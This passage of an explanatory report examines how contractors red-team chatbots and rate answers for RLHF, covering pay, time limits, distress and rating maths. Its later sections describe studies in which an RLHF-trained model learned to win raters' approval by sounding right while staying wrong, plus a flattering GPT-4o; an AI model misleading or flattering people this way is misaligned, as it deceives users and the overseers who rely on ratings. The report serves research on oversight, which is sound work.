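Secrecy limits what a contractor can do with a finding. One language specialist told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier strictly forbade workers to discuss their suspicions about who the client was. A contractor who finds a fault in a model under such rules may not know whose model it is. He then wouldn't know which lab to warn, even if the law protected him for doing so, and couldn't check whether a later version still had the fault. Researchers also have trouble getting access. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on 22 interviews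 with practitioners, partly because companies often do this testing in confidential settings.

### What a red-team task records

Anthropic's study predates ChatGPT, and its largest model would be weak by today's standards, but it describes the workflow step by step. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. They made 38,961 attempts to get a model to misbehave. The models came in three sizes, each in four versions with different safety measures.

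A worker first read a warning and accepted the terms. He wrote a short note on what he planned to try and then chatted with the model, usually for no more than four turns. At each turn the model gave two answers, and he picked the more harmful one. At the end he rated from 0 to 4 how successful he had been at making the model say something bad. Five such conversations made up one paid task.

Anthropic used the workers' choices between answers to train a reward model that scored harmlessness, then used that model to make other models safer. The workers' knowledge therefore went mostly into training, much as a rater's does. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no clear trend. Workers reported success in about 35% of attempts, and about 50 of them made 80% of all the attempts.

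Other people added the harm category later. Three reviewers read each conversation in a random sample of 1,000 and gave it up to two of 20 topic labels. They also rated the attacker's success on a five-point scale, and often disagreed. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers had a kappa of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

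The researchers tried to measure severity by asking how harmful the answers were and how easily someone could act on them, but they saw no clear signal and did not report the results. Part of the problem was that a crowd worker who got a model to write instructions for a bomb might lack the expertise to tell whether they would work.

By 2026 the logging had become more systematic, at least as the vendor Claru advertised it. Its advertisement says red-teamers test models against a fixed list of failure types and record each test in a structured log, which feeds the safety team's tracking system. Successful attacks get priority for fixing. Claru also wants the failed attempts, which it calls "valuable negative evidence". The advertisement describes Claru's intentions, which may not match what happens in practice.

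### What the record leaves out

Suppose two contractors each get a model to reveal something dangerous. One succeeds on the first attempt with a question a curious teenager might ask, and the other needs 60 attempts. If the log includes only the successful prompt, the answer, the harm category and the severity, the two entries look alike. But the first fault is far more urgent, because ordinary users will find it by accident. Anthropic kept the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, so its researchers could at least estimate how often attacks of a given type worked, which they couldn't have done from the successes alone.

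Near misses are just as easy to lose. A model may begin to help and then refuse, as some of Anthropic's did, and a contractor who sees this has learnt that the safeguard is weak. He could record it as a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but not in a yes-or-no field for whether the model broke. If time runs out, the near miss may not be logged at all. An Outlier worker in North Carolina told AlgorithmWatch that when the timer stopped on one task, "the whole thing I worked on was scrapped".

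A log with one entry per conversation also has no obvious place for a hunch that several different-looking failures have the same cause. Labs can recover some of these patterns by computer. Ganguli and colleagues plotted all the conversations on a map that placed similar ones close together, then read through the clusters. They found some groups they had not expected, including a few clever attempts to draw out misinformation. A map like this shows which attacks resemble one another, but not why the attacker thought they would work.

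Anthropic's reviewers often chose the category "Other", which suggested to the researchers that no fixed list of categories was likely to be complete. Vendors still give workers fixed lists. The magazine Inc. found that the safety guidelines of Surge AI, a large vendor, were publicly accessible. According to Futurism, the guidelines dated from July 2024 and covered topics such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Blum (2025) reported for Inc. that workers were to mark a text "Unrelated to Safety" if it claimed that AI would take over the world.

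That rule can be read sensibly, since a prediction about AI is not in itself dangerous content. But a worker would have had to file a model's remarks on the subject as irrelevant even if they thought the remarks revealed something worrying about the model.

Some red-teamers work from even narrower lists. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, two of them at outsourcing firms. One outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four team members each watched for their own set of keywords and kept their discussions within the lists. Such a test can show that a chatbot avoids certain words, but it will miss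 a calm, polite answer that gives a child bad advice. A product manager in school software said his company would usually call such an answer "not good" rather than "harmful".

### Paying for a break

The former Outlier worker who had two hours to break a model also told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he wasn't paid for that time if he failed.

Suppose a red-team task pays $60 for a successful attack. The contractor knows a weakness that works nine times in ten. He also suspects a much more serious one, but thinks he has a one-in-twenty chance of exposing it before time runs out. Trying the known weakness would earn him an average of $54, compared with $3 for the serious one. Unless the payment rises with the seriousness of the fault, the lab will tend to get many examples of weaknesses it already knows about and few of the rare ones that could do the most damage.

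The evidence for the rule is a single anonymous account. AlgorithmWatch makes that account more credible, because two Outlier workers on different continents confirmed that on some projects the company paid nothing for tasks they had not finished within the allotted overtime. Neither source shows what contractors failed to find as a result, so the effect on findings is an inference from the incentive. A vendor could also defend the rule as a way to stop people from billing for two hours of idle chat.

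Anthropic's crowd workers had a different incentive. They got the same money for five conversations whether or not the model misbehaved, so they could earn more by finishing faster. Some reused one fill-in-the-blank request and changed a word or two each time, which produced many attempts but little information. Hourly pay, which Anthropic gave the Upwork freelancers and Claru offers now, avoids both problems. But the lab then needs another way to make sure people are trying, since a contractor looking for a rare fault may work for a week without finding anything.

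### What people still do in 2026

Known faults are also the easiest for software to check. For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, OpenAI retested for weaknesses found in earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attack systems, while continuing internal and external testing. OpenAI's safety overview of the model reports a comparison of Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teamers. A prompt that a contractor wrote to break one model can therefore be used to test the next.

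Anthropic also still used crowd workers and expert panels in 2026. These descriptions show that labs test with both people and machines, but they leave out what share of the testing is automated and how many serious faults each method finds.

Human testers also have blind spots. In 2022, Anthropic staff informally testing the models found a successful kind of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' tens of thousands of attempts. None of the crowdworkers tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learnt some programming. The researchers had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity and later wondered whether they should have mentioned code.

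Of the 15 red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on those available. The interviews predate the systems OpenAI used on Astra, so the complaints about accuracy may be out of date. One academic red-teamer also said that in a field with no existing examples, human experts have to supply the first ones before a machine can generate more. That limitation should last longer than the accuracy problems. If the red-teamer is right, the most valuable thing contractors can offer is a fault nobody has seen before, but paying them per break discourages them from looking for one.

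### From a tester's ear to a system card

In 2024, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found a fault of this kind. The model sometimes began, unprompted, to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI had asked the red-teamers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and test the safeguards while they were still being developed. In one phase, they talked with the model in real time through the voice mode of OpenAI's phone app, and the conversations went into an internal tool for review and tagging.

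OpenAI published the finding in the system card that August. It restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier to catch any departure from them.

Testers working from a list of forbidden topics would probably not have found the voice imitation, because the words themselves could be harmless. These testers had long spoken conversations and were asked to explore. A contractor with two hours to extract forbidden content might have noticed the imitation and moved on, since it would not have counted as a break. The published account credits red-teaming in general, so an outsider can't trace the discovery to one person. People outside OpenAI also can't tell how many other reports from the same testers were never acted on.

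Both outsourced red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' study met resistance to what they found. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defending engineers win to avoid trouble later. The other's team reached the controls behind a weather-forecasting system and found that the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. His leaders had at first wondered whether the team's invented disaster reports might make good publicity, but then they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

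Timing explains some of this. Eleven of the people interviewed said that red-teaming usually started after the software had been built, when a serious finding means expensive rework. That gave the two outsourced testers' bosses an obvious reason to pressure them, but two cases from one country aren't enough to show how common such pressure is.

### What the work does to red-teamers

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and much of the argument since then has relied on comparisons with other jobs. Pendse and colleagues compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. They argue that red-teamers face an extra strain because they have to play the malicious person and so help create the material that disturbs them. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks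 to a virtual woman and showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed content in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. They later discussed their recommendations with 14 people in workshops. They found that the better someone was at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn their language, then bringing it back to the team.

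That finding comes from interviews, and only seven of the interviewees did red-teaming. Across the whole survey, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare and average sleep was fair to good, although people with more exposure slept worse. The nine red-teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. Five of the nine had used professional support, compared with 48 of the 67 respondents overall.

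Anthropic's workers, by contrast, mostly enjoyed the job. They could choose topics they felt able to handle, and they worked only with text. The company surveyed its reviewers about their feelings, but the survey was optional and came only after ten tasks, so it would have missed anyone who had already quit in distress. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) suggests that red-teaming may give workers more agency than moderation does. That seems right for workers who can choose the subject and stop when they like, but much less so for those doing the two-hour task at Outlier.

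Protecting contractors from distress can also limit what they find. If they avoid the subjects that upset them, the lab learns less about those subjects, and child abuse and self-harm were among the less common topics in Anthropic's sample. Some red-teamers in the AURA study worked from prepared lists of prompts, and one was comforted by not having thought them up. But a person who only runs other people's prompts is less likely to discover a new fault.

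### What task designers tell them

Consent forms are common but don't guarantee a free choice. Among the data workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign one for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. These figures cover all kinds of data work, not only red-teaming.

For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 designers of crowd work tasks, 16 from industry and 7 from universities, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Nine had designed tasks in which workers write prompts to provoke harmful answers. Some designers gave explicit warnings about hate speech or possible distress. Others thought an honest description of the task was warning enough, and one only listed keywords such as "toxicity".

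Several designers feared that a clear warning would spoil the data by suggesting answers to workers or driving away the more sensitive ones. Others had found the opposite, including one who got more short, vague answers when he had not warned people properly. The fear seems less justified for red-teaming than for an opinion survey, since red-team contractors already have to know that they are looking for harmful output.

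The designers also lacked good ways to hear from the workers. One had stopped collecting feedback because he believed that people exaggerated their complaints when given the chance. Another told workers they could leave at any time without harming their standing, but they would lose the pay for the task. On one platform the feedback form appeared only at the end, so a worker who found the material unbearable and left early never saw it. One designer worked around this by adapting a survey tool to show a form whenever somebody tried to quit.

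## What do time limits, low pay and poor training do to the ratings?

Controlled experiments have shown that raters overlook factual errors in confident answers, and that better pay makes people work more carefully on some tasks. But nobody outside the labs seems to have traced a fault in a released model to a vendor's deadlines or wages, so that link is still inferred from workers' accounts of their jobs.

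### What workers say about time, pay and training

The fullest account comes from a survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said their employer paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns about $11.76 an hour.

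Tasks came with an average estimated time for 69% of respondents. More than half of these respondents, or at least a third of everyone surveyed, said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% said they skipped or escalated tasks for lack of time at least once in a while, and 33% did so every week. Skipping protects the data if the task goes to somebody with more time, but if everybody has the same five-minute limit, it goes to whoever is most willing to guess. Google's December 2024 rule also gave Gemini's raters less freedom to skip tasks.

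The time limit can also cut workers' pay. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video against the rules, even when the video lasted three hours. As this worker understood the system, someone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Another Telus rater reported earning $14 an hour, which would fall to $7 for time spent on such a task.

Workers at other vendors describe similar time pressure. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A rater hired through Digitive checks facts all day, with five minutes for each task. Another Digitive worker remembered the head of the Google rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the vendor had not yet won the project.

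In the Guardian's interviews, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli quotes in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a GlobalLogic rater said her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 after six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, check and rate about 500 words per response. If she was comparing two responses, reading them at an ordinary pace would take about four minutes, leaving eleven to check every claim. A Google Search rater in Oklahoma wrote in an essay for Fortune (2024) that she had a few minutes per result and needed more to do the job properly.

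At least one company document supports the raters' accounts. In 2023, Bloomberg obtained Google's guidelines for rating Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, in Popular Science, reports that raters sometimes had only three minutes. The guidelines told them to grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, adding, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." This instruction is reasonable if Google measured accuracy in some other way, but a high rating was not evidence that anyone had checked the facts.

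Training was another common complaint. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, while 36% called it ineffective. The survey's summary reports that 87% regularly get tasks they are not adequately trained for, but the breakdown adds up to 83%: 20% several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. The summary probably counted everyone except the 13% who answered "never". Once a month is also a loose definition of "regularly", so the 46% who get such tasks at least several times a week are a better measure of the problem.

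Workers who lack training could still learn from their mistakes if they knew how the vendor judged their work. But half of the respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% very unclear. Some never learn why a reviewer rejected their work. One fact-checker in Florida guessed that bad instructions, often revised three or four times in quick succession, cause three-quarters of the unusable work. Raters working from different versions would disagree even if all of them were careful.

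The survey has several weaknesses. Recruiting through social media and workers' networks probably attracted dissatisfied workers, and a union that organises these workers helped to run it. It covers many kinds of data work besides rating chatbots. Some of its figures are inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another. Most importantly, it measured whether workers felt they had enough time but not how accurate their work was, and people who feel rushed can still choose the right answer.

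### How a bad rating changes the reward

Some bad ratings do far more damage than others, and a little mathematics explains why. Labs commonly turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and e is the constant, about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's reward rises further above B's. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefer A, the gap between the rewards is ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

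In the earlier question about the two medicines, answer A is clumsy but warns of an interaction, while answer B is fluent but misses it. If 80% of careful raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

Now suppose 30% of the ratings are random because some raters ran out of time. Half of those go to A by chance, so A gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of all ratings. The gap shrinks to about 0.90, but the ratings still clearly favor A.

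Suppose instead that the hurried 30% always choose B because it looks better at a glance. A's share falls to 0.7 × 80% = 56%, and the gap falls to about 0.24. The same number of hurried ratings now removes more than four-fifths of the gap. If the share of hurried raters rises above 37.5%, most ratings favour B, and the reward model learns to score the dangerous answer higher.

The table shows how likely it is that a majority of raters will choose A as their number grows.

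| Ratings | Share for A | Reward gap | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 30% random | 71% | 0.90 | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 30% always choose B | 56% | 0.24 | 61% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 40% always choose B | 48% | −0.08 | 46% | 34% | 10% |

Random clicks pull every comparison towards 50%, but they can't push one past it. In a small sample they may still give the wrong result by chance, and collecting more ratings removes that risk. More ratings don't correct a mistake that raters share, because the extra raters make it too. In the bottom row, more data makes the lab increasingly sure of the wrong answer. Labs rarely ask a thousand people about one pair, but a reward model pools what it learns from many similar pairs, so the same logic applies.

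Even a small shared preference can grow during training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of a shift from 50% to 53% in favour of one kind of answer, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. The lab then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength λ for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the extra reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), so the odds more than triple if λ is 0.1. How much a real model changes depends on many other details of its training.

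Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under the same vendor, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the lab would learn only as much as it would from about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 as an illustration, and nobody has published a measurement of this correlation for RLHF raters.

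The mathematics is the same whatever causes the raters' mistake. It also applies to a lab that uses ratings only to measure a model, as Google says it does, because combining ratings removes random mistakes but keeps the ones raters share.

### Confident answers fool attentive raters

The clearest evidence on whether real raters make shared mistakes comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Its annotators came from Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. One group gave 900 texts, most of them written by language models, an overall score from 1 to 5. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including false statements, refusals and repetition.

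The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while false statements and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would learn that declining to answer is worse than making something up, which is wrong when the question is about medicines.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without the crowd workers' knowledge, then collected judgements on 1,500 answers. The three researchers also checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves to estimate the true number. The crowd workers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

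The raters erred in the same direction, so the mistake was shared. They were also paying attention, since the researchers had included some answers to a different question and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. A vendor's quality check of that kind would have passed almost all of them, although as a group they trusted confident prose too much.

The study is limited because its "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were looking for, and because its models date from 2023 and made more mistakes than current ones. Raters in 2026 probably see fewer errors, but the remaining ones are likely harder to spot.

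Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human approval makes this problem worse. They trained a small language model further with RLHF and had people judge its answers from before and after, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to judge answers about stories. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, so an ordinary reader could get through perhaps a fifth of one in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each piece of code, and could run it.

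RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but raters approved its answers more often. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. On the programming task, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. These raters had a reason to try, since they earned $3 for a correct judgement about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one.

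That paper became a standard citation for the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead, but the claim now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found what they consider major bugs, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their longer post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the software cut each story to 482 tokens during training, so the chatbot usually couldn't have known the right answer. The reward model never saw the story at all. The chatbot could therefore earn a higher reward only by sounding right.

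Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the story task with the whole text, a newer model and written-out reasoning. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the text again, accuracy was much lower, but it didn't fall during training as it had originally. The cuts therefore mattered but don't fully explain the original result. The original researchers replied that many companies truncate text, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human judges who have no time to check a long document.

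That reply is only partly convincing, because a hurried rater can still search a story for a name or a date, whereas this reward model had nothing to search. However, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their criticism does little to weaken its finding that people with a few minutes per task accepted more wrong answers when the model argued for them more persuasively. It is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces a model that argues this way.

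Neither experiment shows that the time limit itself caused the mistakes. Wen and colleagues gave all raters on a given task the same limit, so there was no group with more time to compare them with.

### Would more time help?

Studies that varied the time limit, or measured how long people took, have found smaller effects than the workers' complaints suggest. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. In a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy hardly changed, and people did slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90.

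In the main experiment, 194 workers on Mechanical Turk had 90 seconds to answer, and most submitted before time ran out. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. Showing workers short passages that someone had picked out as relevant did improve their accuracy.

Parrish and colleagues admit that 120 seconds may still have been too short. Nobody can read 5,000 words in two minutes, so all three groups had to skim. The result is weak evidence about the GlobalLogic rater whose limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, because 30 minutes may be enough to check an answer properly. It does suggest that adding a minute to a far too short time limit makes no difference, and that pointing raters to the right evidence can help more.

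For simple tasks, a strict time limit may do no harm. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), people classified images shown only briefly and maintained good accuracy compared with people in an earlier project who had no limit. Participants with the longest limit, two and a half seconds, said they would have liked to answer sooner. A short deadline also makes pay more predictable when everybody needs about the same time.

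The link between time and quality differs even among tasks that look alike. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) examined how workers matched names in a text to database entries. Slower workers did better on some names and worse on others. In one dataset, the best judgements took between 80 and 600 seconds. "Switzerland" was easy to match at a glance, whereas "Southern Avenue" needed more thought, so a single average time would suit neither.

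This partly supports the workers. An average time may be fair across a whole day but far too short for the tasks where errors matter most. Someone rating chatbot answers might need one minute for a birthday poem and twenty for a question about drug interactions. If the system pays for at most five minutes on each, the rater can't apply the time saved on the poem to the drug question.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked people's mouse movements as they compared two answers. The results suggest that people prefer to confirm that the answer they chose is good rather than check that the other one is bad. In the medicines example, such a rater might reread the fluent answer, find nothing obviously wrong, and never look into the interaction that the other answer mentions. The paper suggests treating unusually fast reading as a sign of a poor rating, and repeated rereading as a possible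 sign of doubt.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise warns that time pressure leads raters to rely on superficial features. It recommends realistic time limits and pay that does not penalize careful thought. This advice is sensible, but a simple experiment that a vendor could run in a week is missing. The vendor would give similar raters the same long chatbot answers, randomly assign them different time limits, and compare their ratings with those of experts who have all the time they need.

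### What higher pay buys

Low pay could harm ratings in at least two ways: raters may try less hard, or the best ones may leave. Experiments have mostly examined the effect on effort.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. At random, some workers were also promised a dollar if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found, some were told they would get the extra dollar regardless of performance, and some got no bonus.

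Workers with either kind of bonus found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those with no bonus. The researchers also told half of the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. People on Mechanical Turk probably work partly out of fear that a customer will reject a poor job and refuse to pay, so a higher payment gives them more to lose.

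Earlier experiments had found less benefit from higher pay. In one that Ho and colleagues discuss, it led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them any better. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Some of the earlier tasks were so easy that people did them well for very little money. In the bonus study, the basic pay was one cent and even the smallest bonus was four cents, which may already have been enough to get everyone's best effort.

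They also tested bonuses on four tasks. Bonuses improved the work only on tasks where people who spent more time did better. Checking a chatbot's facts should be such a task because it resembles proofreading, in that a rater who looks up more claims may find more errors. But a bonus won't help raters who lack the knowledge to recognise an error, such as a former schoolteacher checking answers about cancer treatment.

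In the study of bonuses, workers' effort and the quality of their work fell when the bonus dropped from one task to the next, and improved when it rose. Workers seemed to judge each payment against the previous one. A vendor that cuts rates halfway through a project might therefore do more harm than one that pays a steady low wage, but an experiment with two short tasks is weak evidence about people who do this work for a living.

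How a vendor pays may matter as much as the amount. Payment per task rewards rushing, as it did for Anthropic's crowd workers, but *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that a vendor can create the same pressure in hourly work by setting quotas. The average estimated times at Telus and GlobalLogic have much the same effect, so workers who are nominally paid by the hour still have to hurry.

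These experiments lasted minutes, so they could not measure who quits. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that their respondents had worked for their employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three years. If experienced raters leave for better-paid work, those who remain may try just as hard and still produce worse ratings.

### Tired and distressed raters

Fatigue can show in the pattern of a person's answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at first, and between 1.7 and 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common from the fifth batch on, as agreement between the annotators fell most steeply.

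The change was clear in two of the three annotators and weak in the third. Three people are too few to show how common the problem is, and boredom or growing confidence could explain some of the change, since there was no rested group for comparison. Still, a vendor could look for such runs with almost no extra work because it already has the labels in order.

When tired annotators repeat their previous label in a comparison task, the errors may be mostly random, because the better answer is on the left about as often as on the right. If tiredness instead makes them all take the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, they bias the ratings in the same direction.

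Distress might also bias raters in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, without data from raters, that people under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user at once, agree without reservation and delay practical advice. If so, a vendor that sends its raters upsetting material for weeks could train a chatbot to offer too much comfort to people in crisis. That possibility is disturbing given the trouble OpenAI had with a flattering GPT-4o.

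Testing the theory about distress directly would require records of what each rater had seen and for how long, which only labs and vendors have. A chatbot might comfort too much for simpler reasons, such as a company's wish to keep its users talking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite earlier research showing that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's own views. That preference could explain why a model trained on ratings might flatter, without any theory about distress.

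### What vendors and labs can repair

The usual remedy is to collect several ratings of each answer and combine them. As the table shows, this works very well against random mistakes. The ratings can also be combined in more refined ways than a simple majority vote. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* describes using the time each worker took to help decide how far to trust a judgement. But weighting the ratings differently won't help if fast and slow workers are all swayed by confident prose.

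Vendors also mix in check questions, often called golden questions, to which they already know the answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that a lab needs some check like this because it can't directly observe how much care an annotator put into a preference, and research has found that wrong labels can significantly harm the trained model. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), the right answer to a check question must be nearly certain, and the question must look like any other, or annotators will put effort only into the checks.

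The theory in that paper also shows that checks are less powerful than a statistician might expect. Normally, a test's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of questions. But annotators who know about a test adjust their effort to it, so its error falls only in proportion to about 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. To halve the error of a 100-question test, a vendor would need about 320 questions.

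Because the answers to check questions must be certain, vendors will tend to choose questions that are easy to agree on, where raters are least likely to share a mistake. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study passed an attention check and still missed false statements. A better check would be a fluent, confident answer containing one serious error that a qualified person had confirmed. Experts would need time to write these, but a lab could reuse each one with hundreds of raters.

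Letting raters say they don't know is cheaper. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends an "unsure" option that carries no penalty. In the medicines example, if the hurried 30% chose "unsure" instead of B, the lab could set their answers aside and recover the careful raters' 80%. The lab could also use a high rate of "unsure" answers to identify questions that needed a specialist. For this to work, the vendor would have to pay workers for the time they spent on tasks they marked "unsure" and leave those tasks out of their accuracy scores.

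Better software can make answers easier to compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that breaks two long answers into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and links those that cover the same point. A rater would see the warning about the interaction with nothing opposite it. In a study of 160 participants, the interface raised accuracy by 4.7% compared with the usual layout, and by 6.4% when people were unsure.

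That study measured accuracy as agreement with the choices in a well-known collection of human preferences. If the people who made those choices had a weakness for confident answers, a rater with the same weakness would have scored as correct. Shi and colleagues also found that their layout added an average of 18 seconds to each comparison. If a vendor adopted it without raising the average estimated time, raters would have to save those seconds elsewhere in their work.

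## What happens when raters use AI, guess or sabotage the work?

A rater with five minutes and a question she can't answer can easily ask a chatbot. Vendors working for OpenAI dismiss people who do this, while a rater on Google's Gemini says his employer encouraged it. Another contractor admits to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

### Dismissed for using AI

In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of his claims are much better supported than others.

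| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Some OpenAI projects include more than 10,000 contractors | One internal document |
| Contractors who review other people's work may not use AI | One internal document and three contractors |
| Vendors have dismissed people for using AI | Two contractors, and what one contractor presented as a termination letter |
| People use AI "all the time" | One contractor |
| A rater picks the worst answer on purpose | The rater, who has worked for various AI companies |

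Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. This doesn't establish how often Mercor enforces the rule. Cox reports that OpenAI declined to comment.

The internal document sets rules for reviewers, whose job includes catching colleagues who use AI. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate or check their grammar. They also may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the document calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work, and judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide, but this secrecy also makes it hard for a wrongly accused rater to contest the accusation.

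The contractor with the termination letter admitted to using AI. The letter cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor told Cox, adding that there was no joy in the job.

### Told to ask Gemini

Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, described the opposite instruction. In an August 2025 interview with the media outlet More Perfect Union, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote, he said that raters who did not know something were told to ask Gemini instead of researching it themselves. An hour of research might have produced the right answer, but he said the people in charge wanted as many ratings as possible: "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes and move on".

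Lauzon gave his name, which few raters do, but he is one source and belongs to the union that published the quotation. Other GlobalLogic raters describe time limits that make his account plausible but don't confirm it.

Raters who use AI when it is forbidden hide it, so the lab can't tell which ratings to discard. If AI use is encouraged, a vendor could ask raters to tick a box when they have consulted a model. However, an instruction like the one Lauzon describes sends all raters to the same model, in this case the one they were supposed to be judging. If Gemini wrongly answers that two medicines are safe together, it may repeat the error when a rater uses it to check that answer. Since Google says it uses ratings to measure its systems, part of that measurement would then come from Gemini's assessment of its own answers.

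### How many workers use AI

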